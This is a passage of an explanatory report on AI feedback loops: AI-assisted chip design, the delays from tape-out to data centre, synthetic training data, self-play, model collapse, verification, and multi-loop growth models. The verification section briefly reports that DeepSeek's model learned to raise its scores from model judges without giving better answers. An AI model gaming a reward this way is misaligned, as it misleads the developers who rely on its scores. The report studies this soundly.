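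Redwood comes closest to doing so with a single system. Qwen ran on the prototype and suggested improvements to its circuit timing and kernels, which Architect Labs used in the next version. The company calls this "an early step toward recursive self-improvement". But Alibaba had already trained Qwen on other hardware, and Redwood only ran the finished model. Redwood is also a chip for robots and drones, so it will not be used to train a leading model.

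Jalapeño could contribute indirectly once OpenAI uses it at large scale, which the company plans to start doing by the end of 2026. If the chip makes models cheaper to run, OpenAI can afford more AI agents for research, including research on chips. Training would still depend on other hardware, and people designed most of Jalapeño.

Google uses AI to help design the chips on which it trains AI, though AI's share of each step is small. Several generations of TPUs contain AlphaChip layouts. Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs, Gemini proposes the changes in AlphaEvolve, and one of AlphaEvolve's circuits is going into the next TPU. According to Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs*, the company worked with Google DeepMind to design its latest chips, one of which is mainly for training. Human engineers still did most of the design in every generation. Without figures for how much AI's contributions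 improved the finished chips, nobody outside Google can tell whether this loop adds much to the ordinary progress from one TPU to the next.

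## How quickly can better chip designs become more computing power?

A finished chip design adds no computing power until a factory has made the chips and a data centre has installed them. AI already shortens parts of the design work, but most of the work after the design goes to the factory is physical and takes months or years.

### From tape-out to a working data centre

A chip factory starts with a wafer, a disc of silicon about 30 centimetres across, and builds the circuits on it in thousands of steps. Machines then test the wafer and cut it into pieces called dies. A die needs very fast access to a model's parameters, so the next step, packaging, puts it beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* describes the usual method, TSMC's CoWoS, which connects the die to the memory through a thin layer of very densely wired silicon.

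Most of the durations in the table come from Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, and those for testing and packaging come from its data on chip components.

| Stage | Usual duration |
|---|---|
| Processing the wafer | Several months |
| Testing the wafer and cutting it up | 1 to 4 weeks |
| Packaging, final assembly and testing | About 8 weeks |
| Buying tens of thousands of finished chips | About half a year |
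| Building a data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| Adding machines to an existing chip factory | About 2 years |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

These times overlap, because a company can build the data centre while the factory makes the chips. It also needs no new factory if an existing one has room. In the best case, the first chips could be in use about half a year after tape-out. But engineers usually test samples before they order large numbers, which adds time. If OpenAI keeps to its plan, its Jalapeño chip will take about a year to go from tape-out to large-scale use.

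### A better design helps only new chips

Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power and adds 150 a year. After one year it has 250. If a new design doubles what each chip can do, the same number of new chips adds 300 units and the total is 400, only 60 per cent more than with the old design. If the new chips arrive halfway through the year, the total is 100 + 75 + 150 = 325, a gain of 30 per cent.

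The gain grows as new chips make up more of the company's computing power. After two full years of the new design, the company has 700 units instead of 400, or 75 per cent more. A better algorithm avoids this delay because it also runs on the chips already installed.

If anything, the example understates growth. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, which would turn 100 units into 300. Even with rapid growth, old chips stay important for years. In Epoch AI's data on Nvidia, older generations tend to fall below half of the total only about four years after their introduction.

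Forethought estimates, based on the growth of Nvidia's revenue, that factories would need about 12 months to make as many AI chips as already exist. Making enough for the largest training runs could take less time if companies reserved a bigger share of the new chips for them. The chip-design loop could therefore begin its next round well before most of the world's chips were of the new design.

### Where past gains came from

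The total computing power of new chips can grow when engineers improve the design or when factories adopt a finer manufacturing process or make more chips, and these gains multiply. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom shipped 65 per cent more of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, about 800,000 in all, and that their combined computing power doubled. The average chip was therefore about 1.2 times as powerful as before, so most of the growth came from making more chips.

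Separating design from manufacturing requires comparing single chips. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, reported in *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), a talk at the Hot Chips conference, that the speed at which one Nvidia chip could run a trained model had risen 1,000-fold in about ten years.

| Source of gain | Factor | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers | About 16 | Chips moved from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers, which need much smaller circuits |
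| Complex instructions | About 12.5 | One instruction now starts a whole block of multiplications |
| Sparsity | About 2 | Chips can skip some multiplications by zero |
| Manufacturing process | About 2.5 | Factories moved from 28-nanometre to 5-nanometre technology |

The first three are design gains, and together they come to a factor of 400. Measured in doublings, design accounts for almost nine tenths of the progress. But the 1,000-fold figure is a gain in peak speed, and it compares operations on short numbers with operations on long ones. Work that needs precise numbers gained much less. Researchers also had to learn how to run models on short numbers without losing too much accuracy, so some of the gain came from algorithms.

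A later version of the slides, from the National Academies, extends the comparison to Nvidia's B200, for a total gain of 5,000-fold in 12 years. Manufacturing still contributed only a factor of 3. The B200 used even shorter numbers, of 4 bits, and had twice as much silicon. Efficiency rose 1,250-fold, which implies that each chip used about four times as much power as the one from 12 years earlier.

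Designers cannot repeat all of these gains. Cutting each number from 32 bits to 4 took three halvings, and only two more are possible before reaching a single bit. Putting more silicon in each chip also uses up factory capacity. Further gains will need new ideas, as those of the last decade did. Merritt explains in *Heeding Huang's Law* that engineers a generation ago could rely on the physics of ever smaller chips, but now they must invent and test new ingredients for each new processor. AI could do more of this inventing and testing.

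Forethought estimates very roughly that chip technology could improve another 100-fold within the current approach. A million-fold gain might be possible if chips came close to Landauer's limit, the minimum energy that ordinary computing must use to erase a bit of information. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could conceivably go further. Genewein and colleagues estimate that compute per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year. At that rate, a 100-fold improvement would take about 11 years. A feedback loop that delivered a tenfold gain each year would achieve it in two years.

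### Chip supply in late 2026

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, which is growth of about 2.5-fold a year. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, it grew roughly sixfold. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the apparent slowdown is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations. The figures don't yet include Nvidia's newest chips, called Rubin.

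Newer chips have improved by more than their raw speed suggests, at least for running AI agents. Epoch AI also found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power, measured in operations per second, grew only 2.6-fold.

Packaging and memory constrained the production of AI chips more than dies did in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90 per cent of the world's CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced dies. In principle, AI companies could have obtained eight times as many dies by outbidding the makers of phones and other devices, but there was almost no extra packaging or memory for them to buy.

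Packaging capacity has grown quickly, but its growth is slowing. According to industry estimates collected by Epoch AI, TSMC could package 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 two years later. The estimate for the end of 2026 is 90,000 to 110,000, an increase of about 40 per cent in a year. For computing power to keep growing 2.5-fold a year, much of the remaining growth will have to come from more powerful chips.

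*Memory has grown to nearly two-thirds of AI chip component costs* (Somala, 2026) reports that memory rose from 52 per cent of spending on AI chip components in early 2024 to 63 per cent in late 2025. A chip that does twice as much work eases the packaging shortage, because a company needs half as many packages for the same work, but it does little for the memory shortage if it also needs twice the memory.

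Further back in the supply chain, ASML cannot make enough of the machines that print circuits. The company had planned to raise its capacity by 30 per cent in 2027 and possibly by another 30 per cent in 2028 (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*). In October 2026 it said these increases would not meet demand in either year and that it was looking into further expansion (Nordqvist, 2026, *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*).

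Finished chips also need electricity. AI already draws tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every 7 months and the record for power every 10 months, which implies that about 70 per cent of the growth in computing capacity came from more power and the rest from more computing per watt. A site that cannot get a large enough grid connection has to wait or build its own power plant, and large American plants have taken two to six years to build.

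Where electricity is the limit, a chip that is twice as fast but uses twice as much electricity adds no computing power. An efficient design is worth more there than its speed suggests, because the owner can also replace old chips with better ones.

In its analysis of lead times, Epoch AI expected such delays to slow the growth of computing power. Each tenfold increase would add about a year of waiting, so a trillion-dollar computing cluster due around 2030 on the existing trend would arrive around 2035. The leading companies don't yet seem to have slowed down. The forecast was based on 2.2-fold annual growth in OpenAI's compute spending, but Epoch AI has since estimated that growth at threefold a year and Anthropic's at fourfold.

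### Would AGI speed up chip factories?

*Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, by an engineer who develops AI for a Samsung chip factory in the United States, is more pessimistic. It argues that even AGI would hardly change how fast the industry builds chips. It estimates that if AI did all office work at ten times human speed, capacity for advanced chips would grow by 16.8 to 18.2 per cent a year over the next two or three years, instead of the 14 per cent the industry expects. If those rates lasted a decade, capacity would multiply by 4.7 to 5.3 instead of 3.7.

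Only ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Each costs about $300 million and arrives 12 to 18 months after the order. AI could improve the plans for these machines, but ASML's suppliers would still have to grind the optics and make the other parts. Assembling and installing one machine takes seven to nine months.

A new production line also makes many faulty chips at first. Raising its *yield*, the share of chips that work, has usually taken one to two years at the leading edge. Engineers run wafers through the line, look for the causes of defects, adjust the settings and try again. AI could analyse the results of each round much faster, but one round can take months. Simulation is a poor substitute because nobody fully understands how the steps interact. A change at step 50 might cause a defect at step 350.

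Some construction steps also take a minimum amount of time. Concrete often needs about a month to reach full strength, and some equipment has to run for weeks or months before its faults appear. The engineer thinks AI could cut three to six months from construction, which now takes 18 to 38 months.

On this view, robots would add little because advanced factories are already automated apart from maintenance and repair. People can learn the simplest of the remaining jobs in 8 to 10 weeks, and the most demanding technician training takes about two years. Robots would have to prove more reliable than people before companies let them work on such expensive machines.

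Most of these premises are plausible, but they are better evidence that extra chips would be delayed than that there would be few of them. Concrete takes a month to harden whether a company is building one factory or twenty. The number of factories it can build at once depends on the supply of machines, materials and skilled people, and that supply can grow over ten years.

The baseline may also be too low for the chips that matter most to AI. Epoch AI's estimates imply that world output of 3- and 5-nanometre wafers rose by about half, from about 2.5 million in 2024 to 3.8 million in 2025, though some of that increase probably came from using existing factories more fully rather than from new capacity. The engineer calls the estimate of a 20 to 30 per cent faster growth rate a guess, and the post gives one of its main inputs, ASML's output, as about 65 machines a quarter in one place and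 65 a year in another.

Other sources describe labour as a more serious limit. Manufacturing Today's *The US chip boom has a 157,000-worker problem* cites forecasts that the United States could be short of up to 157,000 chip workers by 2030. In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt also identify a shortage of skilled people as a limit on the growth of AI chip production up to 2034, although they still consider a large expansion plausible. If skilled people are the bottleneck, AI that could do their work, or train others to do it, would help more than the engineer suggests.

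AI could help soonest by raising yields, because each improvement produces more working chips from machines that are already in place. Raising a line's yield from 70 to 90 per cent would give 29 per cent more working chips. A line could gain this much only once, and lines that already have high yields have less room to improve.

Better planning could save more time than the engineer expects, because projects usually take longer than is physically necessary. Elon Musk's company xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, while Epoch AI says one to two years is typical. But a chip factory is much harder to build than a data centre, and Colossus is weak evidence about how fast ASML's suppliers could expand.

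Robots matter most to the long-run case. Forethought argues that once robots can do all the physical work, twice as many robots can build twice as much. If they also improved their own technology, doubling their number would more than double output, though scarce raw materials could reduce this gain. Forethought thinks chip production might eventually grow 100,000-fold using energy captured on Earth. The engineer's argument assumes a much smaller change, in which robots replace technicians inside today's factories rather than build the whole supply chain.

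For the next two or three years the engineer is probably close to right, because the machines for those years are already on order and nobody has robots that can build a chip factory. The forecast for a whole decade is much weaker. The engineer would change their mind if, for example, ASML went from making about 65 of its most advanced machines a year to more than 200 within two years. Two increases of 30 per cent would bring production to about 110.

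## Can models generate the data that trains better models?

Developers need training data as well as chips. Most of that data has so far come from text that people put on the internet, and the supply of such text grows far more slowly than the number of chips. The data loop, in which models generate training data for their successors, can make up the difference, but only if the successors learn something new from that data.

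### The supply of human text

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Will we run out of data?* that the web pages in Google's index contain about 510 trillion tokens, each roughly four fifths of a word. The true number could be between a quarter of that and four times as much. They judged that only 10 to 40 per cent of web text is good enough to train on, but that training on the same text repeatedly can be as useful as having three to five times as much text. After both adjustments, they put the usable stock at about 300 trillion tokens.

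The largest training sets at the time held about 10 trillion tokens and were growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate they would reach 300 trillion in just under four years, which agrees with the median forecast of 2028. The full range ran from 2026 to 2032.

Late 2026 is at the early end of that range. The leading companies keep their training sets secret, so outsiders can't tell how close they are to the limit. AI progress has sped up since 2024, but laboratories have also relied more on reinforcement learning, which depends more on problems with checkable answers than on web pages. Even if the forecast is right about human text, it may therefore be a poor guide to when AI will stop improving. Villalobos and colleagues expected that synthetic data, other kinds of data and more efficient learning might keep progress going. They estimated that the web's images are equivalent to another 300 trillion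 tokens and its videos to 1,350 trillion.

### How can a model learn from its own output?

A model can improve by training on data it generates, but if it trains on its own answers without selecting among them, it mostly learns to do what it already does. AlphaZero started with only the rules of its games and a simple learning method, and became better than any person by playing against itself. This seems to conflict with information theory, because processing data by a fixed rule cannot add information to the data.

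*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) explains the contradiction by pointing out that the classical results assume a learner with unlimited computing power. The rules of chess already determine the best move in every position, so such a learner would gain nothing from seeing games. A real learner can't work out all the consequences of the rules, so the result of a long calculation gives it new information.

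The term *epiplexity* refers to the useful part of data, measured as the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract. A page of random digits is unpredictable but has almost no epiplexity, because it contains no pattern to learn. A page that repeats one word also has almost none. Data with high epiplexity may not help with a particular task, because a model can learn a lot of structure that is irrelevant to that task.

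Synthetic data, then, can help only if it contains something the model did not have before. This can be knowledge from people or another model, the result of extra computation, or feedback from outside the model, such as whether a program runs or crashes.

### Rewriting existing text

In the simplest method, a developer asks a model to rewrite a web page, for example as an encyclopaedia article, a tutorial or a list of questions and answers. The developer then trains a new model on a mixture of the rewritten and original pages. This is now standard practice, according to *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026).

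In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters to find out which mixtures of synthetic and web text work. When one third of the training data was rewritten text and the rest was web text, models reached the same level of skill at predicting text five to ten times faster than with web text alone, at least when the training set was large. The best share of rewritten text was usually about 30 per cent, and rewritten text alone gave no speed-up. Textbook chapters that a model had invented from a few keywords did clearly worse than web text when used alone.

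Part of the gain probably came from cleaning up messy text, because the web text in these tests was unfiltered. Roberts and colleagues used a collection already filtered for educational value, and rewriting still helped. It helped less when they switched to another carefully filtered collection, which suggests that rewriting improves good text less.

Kang and colleagues also found that better models did not always produce better training data. Text from a model with 8 billion parameters was more useful than text from one with 3 billion, but text from a model with 70 billion was no more useful than text from the 8-billion model, and sometimes less. A feedback loop requires better models to produce better data, so this result is evidence against rewriting creating a strong one.

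Roberts and colleagues then asked whether a model can outperform the one that rewrites its training data. They trained a 22-billion-parameter model on a mixture with 32 per cent rewrites by SmolLM2, which has 1.7 billion parameters. The new model predicted 10 of 16 kinds of text better than SmolLM2 did, with only about a tenth of the training compute. But the same model trained without rewrites beat SmolLM2 on six of the 16, so its greater size explains part of the success. Rewrites helped most in mathematics and code, where the new information came from specialised collections that SmolLM2 had trained on and the new model never saw.

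Their other experiment removed most of this outside help. Each model was trained on only 5 billion tokens of web text, and the rewriter was a model of the same size trained on the same text. To learn to follow the rewriting instructions, it was also trained on just 1,000 rewrites by a stronger model. Models trained without rewrites began to get worse after about three passes through the text. Adding rewrites produced better results than the best run without them at every model size, up to 3 billion parameters. For the largest model, the best share of rewrites in the training data rose from 13 to 71 per cent as compute increased.

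That experiment added hardly any new facts, so the gain must have come from making better use of the old ones. A model that sees the same page many times starts to memorise its wording, whereas different versions of the page share little except their content. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a related method. Ordinary training treats each document separately, but in this method a model also learns how related documents depend on one another and then writes new ones. This also produces useful training text from a fixed collection.

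In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) measured how much more useful a small amount of training text becomes when it is rewritten. A separate model rewrote each of 164,000 web documents 32 times, producing about 18 times as much text as the originals contained. This had the same benefit as having 1.48 times as many originals, and further rewrites would have added little. Joining all the versions of a document into one long text raised the figure to 1.64. Inserting explanations of how each part of the original leads to the next raised it to 1.80.

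These models had only 300 million parameters, so the figures may differ for leading models. But if training sets have to grow 2.4-fold a year, stretching the text 1.8-fold covers about eight months of growth. Neither Kim and colleagues nor Roberts and colleagues ran a second round, in which the improved model rewrites the text for its successor. On this evidence, rewriting gives a worthwhile one-time gain, but it is not known whether further rounds would add to it.

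### Keeping the answers that pass a test

Rewriting can preserve mistakes or add new ones, because usually nobody checks the result. For problems with known answers, a developer can instead ask a model the same question many times, use a verifier to mark the answers, throw away the wrong ones and train the next model on the rest. If a model has a one-in-ten chance of solving a problem on each attempt, 16 attempts will include at least one correct solution 81 per cent of the time. The next model can then learn to solve the problem on its first attempt.

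The new information comes from the verifier, which separates right answers from wrong ones, and from the computation spent on the extra attempts. The method stops working on problems far beyond the model's ability. If the model succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, 16 attempts will almost always yield no correct answer.

Reinforcement learning turns this into a continuous process, in which the model changes after each batch of answers and also learns from the wrong ones. The Chinese company DeepSeek described how it did this in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its experimental model, R1-Zero, gave 16 answers to every question. For mathematics, a program compared the final result with the correct one. For programming, it ran the code on a set of tests. Each answer then received a score relative to the others in its group:

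score = (reward − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation in the group

If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and 4 of the 16 are right, each right answer scores +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. Training then makes the model more likely to reason as it did in the high-scoring answers. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from them.

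R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, well above the average for human competitors. DeepSeek did not give the model worked solutions during this training. The model's answers grew longer, and it began to check its steps and try other approaches.

However, people had supplied the questions and the correct answers. The model's initial training had also included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models, and DeepSeek acknowledges that its model may have indirectly picked up knowledge from them.

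### Environments that AI helps to build

Questions with one answer are very short exercises, so to train agents for longer work, developers build environments in which a model takes actions, sees the results and receives a score at the end.

To build a programming environment, a developer might start with a bug that people once fixed in a public software project. The developer restores the faulty version, lets the model edit files and run commands, and then runs a set of tests on the result. The tests must fail on the faulty code and pass on the known repair. AI can help with nearly all of this work. It can find suitable bugs or insert new ones, write missing tests and install the software. It can also program an imitation online shop where agents practise placing orders.

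Beren Millidge's essay *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) describes near-perfect copies of websites such as Amazon and Airbnb, which laboratories use alongside many recordings of people doing typical tasks. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including environments. The companies keep most of their environments private, so it is hard to know how much of the building AI already does, but spending on that scale suggests that people still do a good deal of it.

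The new information comes from how the environment responds. If code crashes, the model has made a mistake, no matter who set the exercise. An imitation online shop is less informative because it contains only what its builders put in, and an agent may learn habits that fail on the real site. When a model writes both the exercise and the test, any mistake in the test becomes part of what the next model learns. Genewein and colleagues think that training on a model's own interactions, in simulations and in the real world, might overcome a shortage of good data relatively smoothly.

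### Self-play

In self-play, the model generates both the problems and the solutions it trains on. When AlphaZero played against itself, the rules determined who won, so nobody had to judge the games, and its opponent was always about as strong as it was.

Language models need another source of problems whose answers are certain. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses short computer programs. A model writes a program and an input, and the computer runs the program to find the output. The model then has to predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or work out the program from examples. The computer checks the model's answers by running code.

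The model also has to learn to set good problems. Its reward for setting a problem is

reward = 1 − share of attempts that succeed

unless every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, in which case the reward is zero. A problem that the model solves in two of eight attempts therefore earns 0.75. One that it solves only once earns even more, which pushes the problems towards the edge of its ability.

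Zhao and colleagues applied the method to models that already specialised in programming. Average test scores rose by 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 points for one with 7 billion and 13.2 for one with 14 billion. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 15.2 points in mathematics, although it had set itself only coding problems. On average, the method scored 1.8 points higher than earlier methods that had used tens of thousands of problems chosen by people.

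Larger models set themselves more useful exercises and gained more from them, as a feedback loop would require. But the "zero" in the title refers only to this last stage of training. The models had already learned from enormous amounts of human text and code, and may have been practising skills they already had in rudimentary form. The experiment also doesn't show how far such gains go before they level off. People also have less influence over what a model learns this way. One of the models occasionally produced reasoning that Zhao and colleagues found concerning enough to call for research on safer training.

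### Model collapse

Without a verifier or fresh data, repeated training on model output can make models worse. In a simple example, real data follow a bell curve whose variance, a measure of spread, is σ². Someone draws n values from it, fits a new bell curve to them, draws n values from the new curve and repeats the process.

The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the values from their own mean. The values lie closer, on the whole, to their own mean than to the true one, so the fitted curve tends to be too narrow. The expected shortfall equals σ²/n, the variance of the sample mean:

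expected variance after one round = σ² − σ²/n = σ² × (1 − 1/n)

Each round multiplies the expected variance by the same factor, so after k rounds it is σ² × (1 − 1/n)^k.

| Values drawn in each round | Expected variance left after 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35 per cent | 0.003 per cent |
| 100 | 90 per cent | 37 per cent |
| 10,000 | 99.9 per cent | 99 per cent |

The centre of the curve also shifts. After 100 rounds of 100 values each, it is typically about 0.8 of the original standard deviation from where it began. The curve then covers a narrow range of values around the wrong centre.

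Statisticians often correct the shortfall by dividing by n − 1 instead of n. This keeps the average variance across many runs of the experiment at σ², but only because a few runs end up with very wide curves. In a typical run, the curve still loses nearly two thirds of its variance after 100 rounds.

In language, rare words, facts and styles disappear first. If a phrase occurs on average once in 1,000 samples, a set of 1,000 samples has a 37 per cent chance of not containing it. A model that learns only from a set without the phrase cannot pass it on.

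Shumailov and colleagues (2024) reported this effect in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They analysed it mathematically in simple cases, then trained successive versions of a small language model, each on the output of the one before. Later versions produced more and more errors, and eventually nonsense.

In a reply, *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) objected that developers don't normally throw away their old data. They proved that for linear regression, a simple statistical model, the model's error keeps growing if each round's data replace the previous data, but stays below a fixed limit if the new data are added to the old. Their experiments with language models showed the same pattern.

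In the bell curve example, the variance shrinks more slowly with each round if new values are added to all the earlier ones instead of replacing them. If every round adds n values, round t multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/(n × t²) instead of 1 − 1/n. The share of variance lost in the tenth round is therefore a hundredth of the share lost in the first. With n = 100, the expected variance stays above about 98 per cent of the original, however many rounds follow.

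The internet is closer to this second case, because old pages mostly remain when AI-written ones appear. But it has become hard to tell human-written pages from AI-written ones. Roberts and colleagues used only pages archived before 2023, to limit the AI-written text in their human data.

Kang and colleagues tested a single round of training on synthetic text. They found no decline with rewritten text, but training on invented textbooks caused some of the damage that the theory predicts. Their test doesn't show what would happen after ten rounds. Still, developers who keep their human data and mix in a moderate share of rewritten text seem to face little risk of collapse. To improve their models from round to round, they also need a way to select good examples.

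### Is algorithmic progress really data progress?

Data may have contributed more to past progress than estimates of algorithmic efficiency suggest. These estimates count any improvement that extra compute doesn't explain as algorithmic progress, but Millidge argues that most of that improvement came from better data. Qwen3, an open-weight model from 2025, has nearly the same design as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but is far more capable. Millidge attributes the difference to training data that is more plentiful and much closer to the tasks people care about, including large amounts of synthetic mathematics and code.

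Epoch AI makes a similar point about longer periods. If efficiency had grown tenfold a year, DeepSeek's V3 model would have been about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier. The two designs don't look different enough to explain such a gap.

Millidge concedes that the essay offers little detailed evidence and is "theoretically just vibes", and proposes testing the idea directly by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute.

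Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han ran a test of this kind in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took one published model design and one public data collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models using combinations of the two. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Measured in doublings of efficiency, data accounted for about two thirds of the progress.

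The result supports Millidge, with several reservations. The models were tiny, and small models may benefit more from clean data because they have less room for useless material. Many of the most important design changes matter only at large scale, where they make training possible or stop it from breaking down. Gundlach and colleagues found that two scale-dependent changes explained most of the gain they could reconstruct, but their measure was how well models predict text, which is a poor way to detect the benefit of better data. Also, if the two kinds of progress were independent, together they should have made training about 44 times as efficient over the six years, but Patel and Han measured a joint gain of 1.57-fold a year, or only about 15-fold in total.

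The test also does not show that the data loop has been strong. The newer collections were mostly better selections from the same archive of web pages. AI helped make them, since some of the newest filters are small models that predict which pages will be useful. But developers can improve a selection from a fixed archive only so many times. Patel and Han did not test synthetic data or reinforcement learning, which matter more for recent progress.

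If Millidge is right, the algorithm loop depends on data as well as algorithms. Some of this data work would be easy to automate. An AI system can filter a collection in many ways, train a small model on each version and keep the best. AI already does well at experiments like this, which have a clear score. But laboratories also paid doctors, scientists and programmers to write problems and solutions, and AI would have to match their expertise to replace them.

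Cunningham and colleagues list a lack of good data as a possible bottleneck for this reason, but they also cite evidence against it. The 2024 study behind the usual estimate of a threefold yearly gain suggested that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data, which would ease a shortage.

### What can be verified?

Model outputs are easiest to verify in mathematics and programming. A proof checker checks every step of a formal proof, and a test suite can run in seconds. Genewein and colleagues mention that many of the hundreds of mathematical manuscripts OpenAI's model produced in 2026 came with proofs in Lean, a language that such a checker can read. Proofs like these could become training data that is correct and that no person had written before.

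Most other work has no such test, and an unreliable one does the most harm on problems the model rarely solves. Suppose a test accepts every right answer but also 5 per cent of the wrong ones. If half of a model's answers are right, only about 5 per cent of the answers that pass will be wrong. If only 1 per cent are right on a harder set of problems, then out of 10,000 answers the test accepts 100 right ones and 495 wrong ones, so 83 per cent of the new training data are wrong. A test that works well for practising familiar skills can therefore fail on harder problems, where a feedback loop has to make its gains.

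Reinforcement learning also rewards a model for exploiting weaknesses in the test. For everyday requests, DeepSeek used other models to judge the answers, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because with longer use its model learned to get higher scores without giving better answers. *DeepSeek-R1* names writing as a task for which reliable rewards are hard to construct. Rewards for research judgement are probably even harder to get right. Even the best model in the TASTE experiment often disagreed with experienced researchers, so it would make a very poor verifier for new research proposals.

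Slow tests are a separate problem. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because evaluations took too long, and R1 was hardly better at it than the company's previous model. R1-Zero's training used about 5 million answers. If each answer had taken a week-long laboratory experiment to check, 1,000 laboratories working in parallel would have needed about a century. Long projects have the same problem, since a model may work for days and receive a single score that does not show which of its decisions were good.

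Skills learned on problems with checkable answers might carry over to problems whose answers are hard to check. Zhao and colleagues saw skills carry over between code and mathematics, but answers in both are easy to check. DeepSeek's results at different stages of training are less encouraging. One round of reinforcement learning, mainly on problems with checkable answers, raised R1's score on the AIME mathematics exam from 59 to 74 per cent. Its score on AlpacaEval, in which an AI judge compares answers to ordinary requests, rose only from 50 to 56 per cent. A later round that included model judges raised the AlpacaEval score from 62 to 88 per cent, though part of the gain may reflect what AI judges prefer. These figures are almost two years old, and newer models may transfer their skills better.

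Developers can extend verification by dividing long projects into parts that they can test separately, or by paying experts to grade the results. Dividing projects works well for some AI research. Developers can easily measure whether a change makes training code faster, so models can generate millions of useful practice problems of that kind. But developers may not know whether a research question is worth a year of work until the year is over, and that year produces only one training example.

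## What happens when the loops run together?

Research on algorithms can run out of chips for experiments, and engineers can take months to write and test the code for a new chip. A loop that would otherwise fade may keep going if another loop supplies what it lacks. Suppose a laboratory can afford 100 experiments a week. If new chips do twice as much work for the same money, it can afford 200. If better algorithms then halve the cost of running an AI model, a chip company can run twice as many AI engineers on the next chip for the same money. A better model also earns more revenue, which pays for more work in every loop.

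Estimates of a single loop's strength leave these gains out, because they assume that everything outside the loop stays fixed.

### The network model

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) built these links into a model of economic growth. The model divides the economy into sectors, and research or automation in one sector can make research in the others more productive. A simplified version with two sectors and invented numbers shows how this works.

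Ideas get harder to find, so a technology can keep growing at the same rate only if research effort keeps growing too. When AI does the research, better software and better chips both add to that effort. Each number in the table is the yearly growth in the row's technology that 1 per cent growth in the column's technology can sustain.

| | From 1 per cent growth in software | From 1 per cent growth in chips |
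|---|---|---|
| Growth in software | 0.7 per cent | 0.5 per cent |
| Growth in chips | 0.4 per cent | 0.6 per cent |

On its own, software fades. If it grows by 10 per cent a year, the extra research can sustain growth of only 7 per cent. Growth of 7 per cent can sustain only 4.9 per cent, and so on towards zero. Chips alone fade faster, from 8 per cent to 4.8 and then 2.9. But if software grows by 10 per cent and chips by 8 per cent at the same time, they can sustain

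software: 0.7 × 10 + 0.5 × 8 = 11 per cent

chips: 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 8 = 8.8 per cent

Both growth rates are now 1.1 times as high, and the next step multiplies them by 1.1 again. This factor is the table's *dominant eigenvalue*, the number by which each step multiplies the growth rates once they settle into a stable proportion (here, 10 to 8). Growth accelerates if this number is above one and fades if it is below one.

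In this example growth eventually accelerates even if chips are not improving at the start. Software growth first falls from 10 per cent to 7 and then 6.9, then rises to 7.4 and 8.1 as chips begin to contribute. A slowdown in software would therefore be weak evidence against acceleration if better chips were still on the way. The eigenvalue doesn't determine how long a step takes, and any step that involves chips includes the wait for factories to make them.

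### From revenue to compute

The full model adds an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research and more computing power. Something like this may already be happening. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, estimates in *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* that leading AI companies have multiplied their computing power by 3 to 4 each year and their revenue by 4 to 5. At the midpoints of these ranges, revenue doubled about 1.2 times for every doubling of computing power. If that continued, and companies spent the revenue on chips, each doubling of computing power would more than pay for the next.

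The figures don't show that extra compute caused the growth in revenue, since better algorithms and new customers also contributed. Much of the compute did not depend on earlier sales, because investors have given the companies hundreds of billions of dollars.

The loop also needs enough profitable work for the extra models. 80,000 Hours suggests that a chip which costs about $2 an hour to run might earn $20 or even $200 an hour if it could do a knowledge worker's job. But once everyone has more digital advice than they can use, another chip would earn less than it costs. Robots could postpone that point, because they would let AI do paid physical work as well.

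### Explosive growth within six years

In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues estimate that automating 13 per cent of tasks in every sector of the economy would be enough to make growth explosive, meaning that the growth rate itself keeps rising. They estimate that automating about 8 per cent would double the steady rate of growth.

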